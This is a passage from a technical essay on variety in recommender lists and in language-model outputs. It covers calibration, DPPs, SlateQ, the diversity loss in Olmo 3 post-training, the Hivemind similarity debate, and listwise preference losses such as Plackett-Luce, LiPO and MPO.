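The usual remedy is again to build the list one item at a time. In Kaya and Bridge (2019), *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, the score of item i for user u is

(1 − λ) · s(u, i) + λ · cal(i, RL)

where s is relevance and cal measures how well the list so far, RL, would match the user's proportions once it included i. (Here a higher λ means more weight on the proportions, while in MMR it means more weight on relevance.) A short list can't always match them. A user whose interests divide 60:30:10 should get three, one and a half, and half an item in a list of five, so the smallest interest gets either nothing or twice its share.

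Calibration also limits variety. For the romance fan, a list of five romances and five action films is further from the target than one of seven and three. But seven sequels of one romance and three of one action film match the target perfectly, because the proportions don't depend on how similar the films within a genre are. A calibrated list also matches the user's past choices, so someone who has only borrowed comics will get only comics.

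Kaya and Bridge compare calibration with intent-aware diversification, which treats a user's interests as possible reasons for the current visit and tries to serve each of them. This is close to valuing a slate by its best member for each possible taste. Once the list contains an action film the user would happily watch tonight, another adds little, whereas a calibrated list of ten needs three action films. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, Wang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied the idea at YouTube, diversifying recommendations by what users might want from a visit rather than by how much the videos differed. In live tests, this raised the number of daily active users and users' reported enjoyment.

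### Learning from rankings and valuing lists

The term "listwise" can make a method sound as if it values lists when it only learns from them. A pointwise loss compares the score of one item with its own label, such as whether a user clicked on it. A listwise loss uses a whole ranking. One common version extends the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of ranking three items in the order 1, 2, 3 is

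e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃)) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking the three items in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the rankings in the data more probable.

If the scorer still takes one item at a time as input, training fits the separate scores better, but sorting by them can still produce ten copies of the agency report. Suppose an editor ranks the flood articles A, B, A′, because A′ is a copy of A and is useless after it. The loss lowers the score of A′. Another editor, who has only A′ and B, puts A′ first, and the loss raises its score again. No fixed scores for A′ and B can match both rankings. The same problem arises when developers train language models on ranked lists of responses.

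A set-level objective, such as a determinantal point process (DPP), scores the list as a whole. It doesn't require listwise training. For example, the item quality scores in a DPP can come from a model trained on individual clicks.

A scorer can also take the rest of the list as an input. *CAViaR* (2023), from Meta, describes a video recommender that scored each video separately and relied on hand-written rules for variety. The paper's method instead predicts how much a lack of variety will reduce engagement with each video and adjusts the scores accordingly. In a live test, the main measure of engagement rose by 1.7% and the number of daily active users by 1.5%.

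### SlateQ

A recommender may also aim for what the user does over many visits, which makes the value of a list much harder to learn. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, developed SlateQ to calculate the long-term value of a slate from values for its items. It relies on two assumptions about users:

- **Single choice:** the user consumes one item from the slate or none.
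- **Dependence on the chosen item:** the user's engagement and later state depend only on the item consumed, and not on what else was on the slate.

Under these assumptions, the long-term value of slate A for a user in state s is

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

where Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value of item i if the user consumes it, and P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks it from this slate. The proof is short. By single choice, the slate's value is an average over the possible picks, weighted by their probabilities. Because what follows a pick doesn't depend on the other items, each item needs only one value, whichever slate it appears on.

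The slate's value is still not a sum of separate scores, because the items compete for the user's choice. In the model that Ie and colleagues use to find the best slate, each item has an appeal v, and the user picks it with a probability equal to its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on the slate, including the option of picking nothing. Suppose picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0, and the site has three videos:

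| Video | Appeal | Long-term value if watched |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1 | 10 |
| Prank clip | 3 | 2 |
| Lecture | 1 | 4 |

A slate with the documentary and the prank clip is worth (1 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 5, or 3.2. Replacing the clip with the lecture raises this to (1 × 10 + 1 × 4) / 3, or about 4.7, because the clip draws viewers away from the documentary. Sorting by appeal times value would pick the worse slate, the documentary and the clip. Ie and colleagues show how to find the best slate exactly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

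This competition does not depend on similarity. If the site added a near copy of the documentary with the same appeal and value, the best slate would be the two documentaries, at 6.7. The split into item values would also work with a model of choice in which near copies mainly take viewers from each other. Ie and colleagues suggest one model of this general type, the nested logit, for future work. The second assumption excludes another possible benefit of variety, which is that an unwatched item might make a user curious and bring them back. Ie and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small compared with that of the video the user watches.

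The split makes learning much easier. In a simulation, a program that learned a separate value for each of the 1,140 slates took about six times as long to train. SlateQ also worked when its model of how users choose was wrong. When simulated users instead scanned the slate from top to bottom, SlateQ beat random slates by up to 4.8%, compared with 2.3% for a program that optimized only immediate engagement.

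Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on a small fraction of YouTube users for three weeks and compared it with the existing system, which maximised immediate engagement. Users spent significantly more time engaged per session with SlateQ. But both systems filled the slate by ranking items on their individual scores, so the test shows the benefit of predicting long-term value and provides little evidence about variety.

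### Field results from 2025 and 2026

A less favourable result comes from the pass Culture, a French government programme that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, concerts and other cultural activities. Its managers want users to try unfamiliar things. Ibrahim and colleagues added a DPP to the app's recommender. The recommender retrieved 1,000 items for each user, and the DPP drew 60 of them for the homepage. One version gave each item a quality score based on how well it matched the user, and the other gave every item the same score. The researchers measured novelty by giving each recommendation up to 6.5 points for features that were new to the user, such as its category or type of venue. The live test lasted ten days.

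| Recommender | Users | Click rate | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a DPP | 137,188 | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| DPP with personal quality scores | 132,063 | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| DPP with equal quality scores | 131,458 | 0.29% | 3.59 |

Clicks fell by 37% with personal quality scores and by 46% without them, while novelty rose by 12% and 15%.

This added a lot of variety. In an earlier comparison on stored data, the average match between users and recommendations was 0.525 without a DPP, 0.399 with a DPP that used personal scores, and 0.381 with one that used equal scores. Personal scores recovered only about an eighth of the match lost with equal scores. One reason may be that Ibrahim and colleagues shortened the vectors to 64 numbers to save time. A DPP gives a value of 0 to any set with more items than the vectors have numbers, so a set of 60 has to spread over nearly every available direction.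 They plan to give quality more weight, which seems necessary given these results.

The recommender may have served its public purpose even though clicks fell. The programme might accept losing many clicks on comics if users clicked on more plays and exhibitions than before. But the novelty score measures what users were shown, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't break down the clicks by how new each activity was to the user.

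*Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a recommender that let users switch a more varied ranking on or off. Over 53 days, they clicked on 65.4% of standard recommendations and 62.1% of varied ones. Since users chose the mode themselves, the gap may partly reflect who switched it on and when, rather than the ranking. The paper concludes that variety works best as an option users control. Carbonell and Goldstein similarly wanted users to set λ.

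In a small case study, *WatchLens* (2026) compared two kinds of suggestion list beside a video, one with videos only from the same category and one drawn evenly from five categories. Each group of participants had one kind of list for two days and then the other for two days. With the varied list, they went back to the main feed more often but left the platform at a similar rate. Going back to the feed could mean that the list contained nothing they wanted, or that it had put them in the mood to browse.

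Other recent results are more favourable. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a test on 10% of users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. One measure of variety rose by 0.097% and completed plays rose by 0.277%, while total watching time didn't fall and more users kept coming back. The new system corrects for biases in past viewing data, so it may have kept users by finding their neglected interests, and the greater variety may have been a side effect. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment at Netflix in which better recommendations increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. This increased variety across all viewers, which could happen even if each person's list became more uniform.

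The results probably differ partly because the aims differed. YouTube and Meta tried to find and add the amount of variety that increases engagement, while the pass Culture added variety to serve a public goal. Companies also have more reason to publish a method they have adopted, and they rarely adopt one that loses users. The favourable results therefore show that carefully tuned variety can increase engagement, but not that adding variety usually does.

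### Behaviour and approval

Most of these tests assigned users to recommenders at random, so they are strong evidence that changing the lists changed users' behaviour on the service and layout tested. In the SlateQ test, the top three positions accounted for about 95% of engagement, so an item added for variety in eighth place would hardly have affected the result. The same item could matter much more on a page that shows eight items side by side, and a café owner reading five names will presumably look at all of them.

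Even on one service, whether a change looks like a success can depend on which behaviour the company counts. YouTube says that when it began using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change because it believed watch time was a better sign of value to viewers. The change would have failed a test that counted only views, just as the pass Culture's DPP fails a test that counts only clicks.

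YouTube acknowledges that watch time can also be a poor measure of what people would endorse, giving the example of someone who stays up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. It therefore also surveys viewers about what they have watched. Surveys come closer to what people would endorse, but their timing matters. Someone comparing two lists may overestimate how much variety they will enjoy, as did some of the students who chose their snacks in advance. YouTube avoids that error by asking users after they have watched a video, but their answers then concern that video, not whether the rest of the list was worth having.

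## How varied the responses of released models are

Researchers measure a released model's variety by sampling several responses to the same prompt and calculating how much they differ. The result depends on what counts as a difference, such as a new idea or new wording. Suppose a user asks five times for a metaphor about time. In one set of responses, three compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. In another set, all five compare it to a river, but in very different words.

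The most common measure is mean pairwise similarity. A program converts each response into an embedding and averages the similarities of all the pairs. Suppose any two rivers in the first set have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.7. Three of the ten pairs are two rivers, so the mean is 0.76. If every pair in the second set has a similarity of 0.76, the two sets have the same mean.

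The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number, which is how many completely unrelated responses would give the observed variety. The program puts the similarities in a square table, divides the table by the number of responses, and finds its eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1 and show how the responses spread over independent directions. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

Five identical responses score 1, and five with no similarity at all score 5.

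| Measure | Three rivers, a thief and a weaver | Five rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of the most common idea | 60% | 100% |

The five rivers get a slightly higher Vendi score, although a user who wants different ideas would prefer the first set. Embeddings reflect wording, length and tone as well as ideas, and neither measure separates these factors. Both measures also use only pairwise similarities, so they can miss differences in how many points a group of responses covers as a whole.

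Lexical variety is the number of different words or word sequences in a text, relative to its length. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain five different words out of eight. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past like water" contain nine out of nine, so the second pair counts as more varied, even though both of its sentences compare time to water and the first pair uses two different metaphors.

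The share of the most common idea comes closest to what the user cares about, but a person or a model has to decide which responses express the same idea. This share also doesn't reflect how the other responses are distributed. An effective number of ideas does, and is calculated by using the share of each idea in the formula above in place of the eigenvalues. But an effective number of about 2 can mean two equally common ideas, or one idea at 80% and three others at 10%, 5% and 5%. None of these measures accounts for quality or shows how much variety there ought to be.

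### Variety at each stage of training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the responses were from 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model as it stood after each stage of training, so researchers can find out when variety falls. Karouzos and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions and sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions about values. Their main measure was embedding distance, which is 1 minus the mean pairwise similarity.

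The developers trained the base model in three ways. They trained the Think models first to imitate about 2.3 million solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, with the reasoning written out, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning. The six RL-Zero models were trained only with reinforcement learning.

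| Share of the base model's variety remaining | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

In the Think models, imitation removed 62% of the variety, and the two later stages made no net difference. The Instruct models lost less at the imitation stage and much more under DPO.

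Imitation reduced variety with one set of examples and increased it with another. Think's imitation stage lowered variety to 38%. Instruct's imitation stage started from that model and used broader examples, which brought variety back up to 62%.

The average Vendi score across all tasks fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. By this measure, sixteen responses from a finished model varied less than two completely unrelated responses would.

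The measures disagreed most on stories. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while the lexical variety of the Think models' stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The finished models expressed similar content in more varied words. A model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Nobody removed bad stories before measuring, so some of the lost variety may have come from them.

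### Imitation and rewards

Most of the Think models' loss of variety happened during imitation training, which used no reward model. Imitation training raises the probability of the text in the examples, so a model trained on uniform examples learns to give uniform responses. Low variety in an assistant's responses is therefore not enough evidence that rewards caused it.

Skobelev and colleagues proved a limit on how far variety can drift from the examples. Let C be the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. Then

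|C(model) − C(examples)| ≤ √KL(examples ‖ model)

With a divergence of 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. If two people give the same answer to a survey question 40% of the time, two answers from the model match between 30% and 50% of the time. The limit is of little use for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the formula no longer limits the difference.

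Rewards may still have contributed indirectly. The Think models' teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning, so they may have copied a lack of variety that rewards had caused in its responses. The responses of text-davinci-002 may have become less varied in the same way.

The Instruct models provide more direct evidence that the preference stage reduces variety. DPO removed more than a third of the variety they still had. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also reduced variety on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it removed another 37% of the base model's original variety.

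The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that rewards alone do little harm to variety, because these models had barely improved on GSM8K. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Training that changes a model's success rate so little can be expected to leave most of its variety in place. In theory, the drift towards one correct answer is also most extreme as the last errors disappear, and these models still made many errors.

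Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data, and advise developers who value variety not to imitate only one or two teachers. The advice is plausible, but they did not vary the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed. The two sets of examples also differed in their tasks and in whether they included reasoning, and the two imitation stages started from different models.

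### Does writing out the reasoning narrow the answers?

The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and this format could itself make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the models answer without reasoning first. With and without reasoning, they measured the variety of the final answers only.

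Variety hardly changed when the models answered without reasoning. It recovered most on stories, where the models regained about a seventh of what post-training had removed, and on a test of following instructions, where they regained about a sixth. Accuracy changed much more, falling by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on harder geometry problems. Reasoning therefore helped the models get answers right, but it was not the main reason their answers were alike.

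The test rules out one explanation, but Karouzos and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from it, that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse on their own. Suppressing the reasoning is only one such change. A different prompt, or a request for several responses at once, might work where it failed.

### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers?

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety over all 16 responses and over only the correct ones. If variety falls by 0.10 over all responses and by 0.06 among the correct ones, 60% of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

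This share was 83% for following instructions with checkable constraints, and between 57% and 64% for mathematics. It was 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. The programming figures may be too low, since general text embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. The Think model's correct programs were quite similar in structure when compared using measures designed for code.

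The base model's correct responses had a Vendi score of about 1.7, and those of the finished models mostly scored between 1.3 and 1.6. This probably understates the drop in variety, because the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of responses and the finished models had more correct ones. On GSM8K, the finished models got about 15 out of 16 right, while the base model got 8 or 9.

The loss matters in practice when users can try several responses. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the finished Think model solved 87.7% on the first attempt and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct did better, solving 98.2% to Think's 95.7%. The Think model's extra attempts apparently repeated the same mistakes more often.

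Variety also affects how much a majority vote helps. Two of the models had about 49% accuracy on algebra problems. A majority vote over 16 answers added 15% for the model trained only with mathematical rewards and 7% for the Think model with its reasoning suppressed. The first model's correct solutions were twice as varied. But a vote counts only final answers, so it helps most when the wrong answers are scattered. Variety among correct solutions is at best a sign that they are.

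### Similarity within and between models

The Olmo 3 results cover one model family at one size. Jiang and colleagues, who also collected the human ratings in Infinity-Chat, tested more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. For 79% of model-request combinations, the mean similarity between pairs of responses was above 0.8.

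Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, had a similarity of 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to describe a set of phone cases. Two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same motto for a social media page. Judging by these figures, a user who asks three chatbots for ideas may get little more variety than by asking one chatbot three times.

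Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses to each request and picked the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about 8 models. The number would be 1 if each model had its own distinct style, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable and the 50 were in effect a random draw. The result is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, although neither extreme shows what 25 independent writers would produce.

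### What to compare a similarity of 0.8 with

These figures were originally compared with the similarity between responses to different requests, such as an introduction to an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median similarity of about 0.11 for such pairs. Almost any two responses to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

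Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. In one version of the comparison, a clustering program separated the ideas by their embeddings. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each response.

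| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

So two responses with different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7, and a fifth to a third of such pairs exceed 0.8. A mean of 0.8 is much less striking against this baseline than against 0.11.

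An effect remains, however, because the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported above 0.8 is 1.9 times the share for different clusters and 3.1 times the share for different labelled ideas. They used min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, and said that ordinary sampling gave even more extreme repetition. The ratios are rough, because the 61.2% comes from responses by the same model, while the baseline draws on a pool of 43 models. Jiang and colleagues also describe averaging the similarities for each request first, so the 61.2% may count requests rather than pairs.

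Even an exact ratio of 2 or 3 would be hard to interpret, because the ratio would exceed 1 for people too. Any group of writers will sometimes repeat an idea, and pairs of responses with the same idea are more alike than pairs with different ones. To find out whether models repeat themselves more than people do, researchers would need people's responses to the same requests, which neither study has. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

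### How many metaphors for time?

The best-known example in the Hivemind study is a plot of responses to a request for a metaphor about time, with each embedding reduced to two dimensions. The responses appear to form two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three clustering methods found more than two groups for every topic, from 4 to 52 depending on the method and settings.

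The number of clusters is a poor measure of the number of ideas, so they also had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 new responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5%, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. In the original models' responses, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

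These labels contradict the description of two clusters, but the responses still look similar. Among the 617 new responses that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Five responses drawn at random from that group would all use a river about 45% of the time. The effective number for all 750 responses was 6.23, but much of the difference came from a few models that often offered a list of metaphors. Such a list helps a user who wants different ideas, but the variety is within one response rather than between responses.

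Time was also an unusually favourable example, since it was the least varied of the 12 topics by similarity within each model and the third least varied by similarity across all the models. People may well often compare time to a river too, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. If so, a model that accurately copied human habits would also use the comparison often, which could be right for imitating survey respondents but tiresome for a poet.

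Newer models did not solve the problem, as far as these measures can show. The similarity between responses from the same model averaged 0.805 across the 15 models and all 12 topics, in line with the original findings.

The current version of the Hivemind paper is more cautious than the text that Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it:

| Point | Text quoted by the critics | Current version |
|---|---|---|
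| Metaphors about time | "just two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| Pairs from different requests | A reference for judging similarity | A reference for the scale only, and not a matched baseline |
| Remedy | General solutions are needed in training | Training is one part of a broader approach, along with changes at the time of use |

The change is incomplete, since the main text still describes "two primary visual clusters". The revised position on remedies is easier to defend. Jiang and colleagues had tested min-p sampling but no change to training, and the failure of one sampling method doesn't show that others would fail. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the measured variety just by rewording the prompt.

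### Models that are more varied than people

Comparisons with human responses, where these are available, show that some models are too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compared programs written by their four small models with people's accepted solutions to the same programming problems. They measured how similar the programs were in structure, ignoring comments and variable names. As with the surveys, they divided the model's similarity by the human similarity, so a ratio below 1 means that the model's programs vary more than people's.

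Before any fine-tuning on human programs, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than people, and both Gemma models were less varied. Qwen3.5-4B was too varied on programs but too narrow on surveys, so whether a model is too varied or too narrow can depend on the task.

The comparison is biased in the models' favour because the human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may come from programs that don't work, just as some of the Olmo base model's variety came from wrong answers.

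Imitating human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety, making two less varied and two more varied. But a small amount of imitation could move a model further from that level. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level, narrowed to less than half as many effective choices as people, and recovered by about 3,000 examples.

### When a user asks for the other side

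A narrow default matters less if users can easily override it. The café owner who gets another pun can ask for a plain name, and an application can get a varied set by asking for one name of each kind. This works only if the model still follows such requests.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training towards one side of a disagreement weakens this ability. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable actions that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions. Some prompts were neutral, and others described one of the two values and told the model to follow it.

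With imitation training, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all neutral questions, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. With further training, the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, a loss of steerability. Both effects appeared with imitation, DPO and RLHF, and carried over to new topics and to answers in the models' own words. A weaker KL penalty increased the loss of steerability under both DPO and RLHF.

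The models also got worse at identifying which of the two actions expressed a given value, mostly on the same questions where they failed to follow instructions. Dierking and colleagues conclude that most failures to follow instructions happened because the models couldn't do so, and that outright refusal explained few of them.

But the models may have had the knowledge and failed to use it. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both values to the right actions, which would happen about a quarter of the time by guessing. Llama-3.1 ended near zero, so it was probably picking the favoured action by habit, regardless of the question. Some models that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words. When Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on recognition questions, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a small number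 of updates, while the default mostly stayed the same. Lost knowledge would probably have taken longer to restore, although the similar wording of the two kinds of question may also have helped.

Whichever explanation is right, a user who asks for the other side doesn't get it. The experiment also shows that a developer can restore steerability without making the default responses more varied. It doesn't measure how much steerability ordinary assistants have lost, since their training combines many aims and rarely favours one side so consistently.

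### Tracing the cause

Comparing finished models can show that their responses are similar, but it provides very little evidence about why. Different companies' models may be alike because they learned from much of the same text, because some learned from others' outputs, or because annotators everywhere like similar responses. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible reasons, but leave the question open. Their tests did not include base models, so the results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

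The Olmo versions narrow down the cause by showing at which training stage variety fell. But how much a stage removes depends on how much earlier stages left. DPO removed 23 points of variety from the Instruct models but only 4 from the Think models, which had already lost most of theirs. If the developers had applied DPO to the base model first, it might have removed the most in both cases, and imitation would have appeared to remove comparatively little. Each version also comes from only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

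Dierking and colleagues come closer to a causal test, because they changed the training themselves. Their experiment shows that a strongly one-sided signal, whether from examples to imitate or from rewards, can make a model's responses less varied. It doesn't test whether scoring responses one at a time reduces variety more than scoring them as a group. To test that, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, and change only how the responses are scored.

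## Training on ranked lists and selected pairs of responses

A labeller who has read a prompt and five café names can rank all five with little more effort than comparing two. The ranking implies ten pairwise comparisons, so a developer learns more from each prompt. To train on it, the developer can use the same extension of the Bradley-Terry model to whole rankings that recommenders use, which is called the Plackett-Luce model. If response k has score sₖ, the probability of ranking K responses in the order 1, 2, …, K is

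P(1, 2, …, K) = product over k of e^(sₖ) / (e^(sₖ) + e^(sₖ₊₁) + … + e^(s_K))

The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks a favourite from all the responses, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to e^s. With two responses, the second choice is certain, which leaves

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry model. DPO extends to rankings in the same way, scoring each response by β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

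### Ranked lists

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) tested this loss against others from research on search engines. A small language model generated eight responses to each prompt, and a larger model estimated how often each response would beat each of the others. Each response's label was its average win rate over the whole list, with its win rate against itself counted as 50%.

The Plackett-Luce loss uses only the order of the labels. It treats a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second list is almost a tie. The method that Liu and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, instead adds up the Bradley-Terry losses of all the pairs and multiplies each by a weight:

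|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log(1 + rankᵢ) − 1/log(1 + rankⱼ)|, where G = 2^label − 1

The ranks come from the policy's current scores. When their ranks are the same in both lists, the best and worst responses in the first list get about 50 times the weight of those in the second. Mistakes near the top of a list also count more than those near the bottom.

They trained on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. A model judged the results against reference texts, and human raters picked the best of three responses, one from each method.

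| Training loss | Judge, summaries | Judge, dialogue | Raters, summaries | Raters, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

Using the whole ranking was no better than using all its pairs. The weights helped, although the judge's preference on summaries was within the margin of error. All these comparisons were between single responses, so they would not have revealed a loss of variety.

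### A chosen group against a rejected group

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO), divide the responses into a chosen group and a rejected group. With s again standing for β times the log-ratio, the loss is

−log( Σ e^s over the chosen responses / Σ e^s over all the responses )

The fraction is the probability that one response, drawn from the whole list with probability proportional to e^s, belongs to the chosen group. When each group contains one response, the loss is the same as DPO's.

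A group of chosen responses can score well on this loss without all of them becoming more likely. Suppose there are two chosen and two rejected responses, each with e^s equal to 1. Raising e^s to 5 for both chosen responses gives a fraction of 10/12, and so does raising it to 9 for one and leaving the other at 1. The loss therefore does not favor raising both chosen responses over raising only one.

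A weighted version, W-MPO, gives more influence to responses whose reward is far from the average for the prompt. It adds α · |S − average S| to each response's s, where S is the reward. This deviation depends only on the rewards, so five copies of a response with unusually high rewards would all get a large weight.

The paper's appendix omits the absolute value from the formula. Training pushes a rejected response down in proportion to its share of the sum over all responses. The absolute value enlarges the worst response's share, so training pushes it down harder, as Gupta and colleagues intend. Without the absolute value, that share shrinks and training pushes the worst response down less.

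The main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, compares a model's responses with those of a reference model and corrects for response length. The win rates were as follows.

| Starting model and data | DPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, existing responses | 16.6% | 18.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, existing responses | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, its own responses | 26.8% | 28.2% | 29.5% |
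| Llama 3 8B Instruct, its own responses | 40.3% | 49.0% | 52.1% |

The DPO figures in the last two rows come from another paper, so the large gap for Llama may partly reflect differences in the training data. In a fairer comparison on Mistral, MPO trained on a quarter of the data still had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO trained on half. Results for Llama improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight.

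### Adding a copy of the best response

To test whether a method like these can learn a preference over sets, a researcher can add a copy of the best response to the list and check whether any response's target score changes. If one does, the researcher can replace the copy with a different response of the same quality. The method is responding to repetition only if the two additions change the target scores differently.

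The Plackett-Luce loss leads to implausible predictions when a list contains a duplicate response. A score depends only on the prompt and the text of one response, so a copy gets the same score as the original, and the other scores can stay as they were. If The Daily Grind and Harbour Coffee are equally good, each comes first half the time. When a second copy of The Daily Grind is added to the list, the model predicts that Harbour Coffee will come first only a third of the time, even though people like it as much as before.

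In LiPO, adding a copy of a response does change the labels. Suppose The Daily Grind beats Harbour Coffee 60% of the time and Coffee Shop 90% of the time, and Harbour Coffee beats Coffee Shop 80% of the time. The labels are 0.667 for The Daily Grind, 0.567 for Harbour Coffee and 0.267 for Coffee Shop. Adding a copy of The Daily Grind lowers them to 0.625, 0.525 and 0.225, and the copy's label is also 0.625. But the change does not depend on repetition, because a different name with the same win rates would have the same effect.

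With MPO, a copy of one good response can lead training to make another good response less likely. W-MPO puts responses with above-average rewards in the chosen group and the rest in the rejected group. If The Daily Grind has a reward of 9, Harbour Coffee 6 and Coffee Shop 2, the average is 5.7 and Harbour Coffee is in the chosen group. Adding a copy of The Daily Grind raises the average to 6.5 and moves Harbour Coffee to the rejected group. Training then makes Harbour Coffee less likely, though it is the only other good name. In the experiments where the models generated their own responses, Gupta and colleagues used the two highest-scoring of five as the chosen group, so two copies of the best name could fill it. Again, a different name with a reward of 9 would have had the same effect on Harbour Coffee.

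LiPO and MPO therefore use more data per prompt but still learn a score for each response separately.

Labelling whole groups does not solve the problem by itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, trained on pairs of groups in which one was preferable as a whole. But they defined a group's reward as the average of its members' scores. If two names score 2 and 1, their group scores 1.5, and adding a copy of the better name raises this to 1.67.

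Their training nevertheless increased variety. To teach a model to pick random numbers, they used evenly spread groups of numbers as the chosen examples and uneven groups as the rejected ones. Suppose the chosen group is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the rejected group is 1, 1, 1, 2. When the loss subtracts one average from the other, the 2s cancel, so training raises the scores of 3 and 4 and lowers the score of 1. The model learns separate scores for the numbers, which offset its existing bias, much as a developer could reward each of the fifty US states differently to even out how often a model names them.

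On 100 test prompts, the version based on DPO spread its numbers more evenly than ordinary DPO 80% of the time. But ordinary DPO, trained on single pairs from the same groups, beat the starting model 99% of the time, so most of the improvement may have come from the choice of examples. In a separate test of general quality, using groups had no advantage over using single responses when GPT-4o labelled the comparisons, and helped only when the labels were noisier.

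### Choosing pairs by rarity

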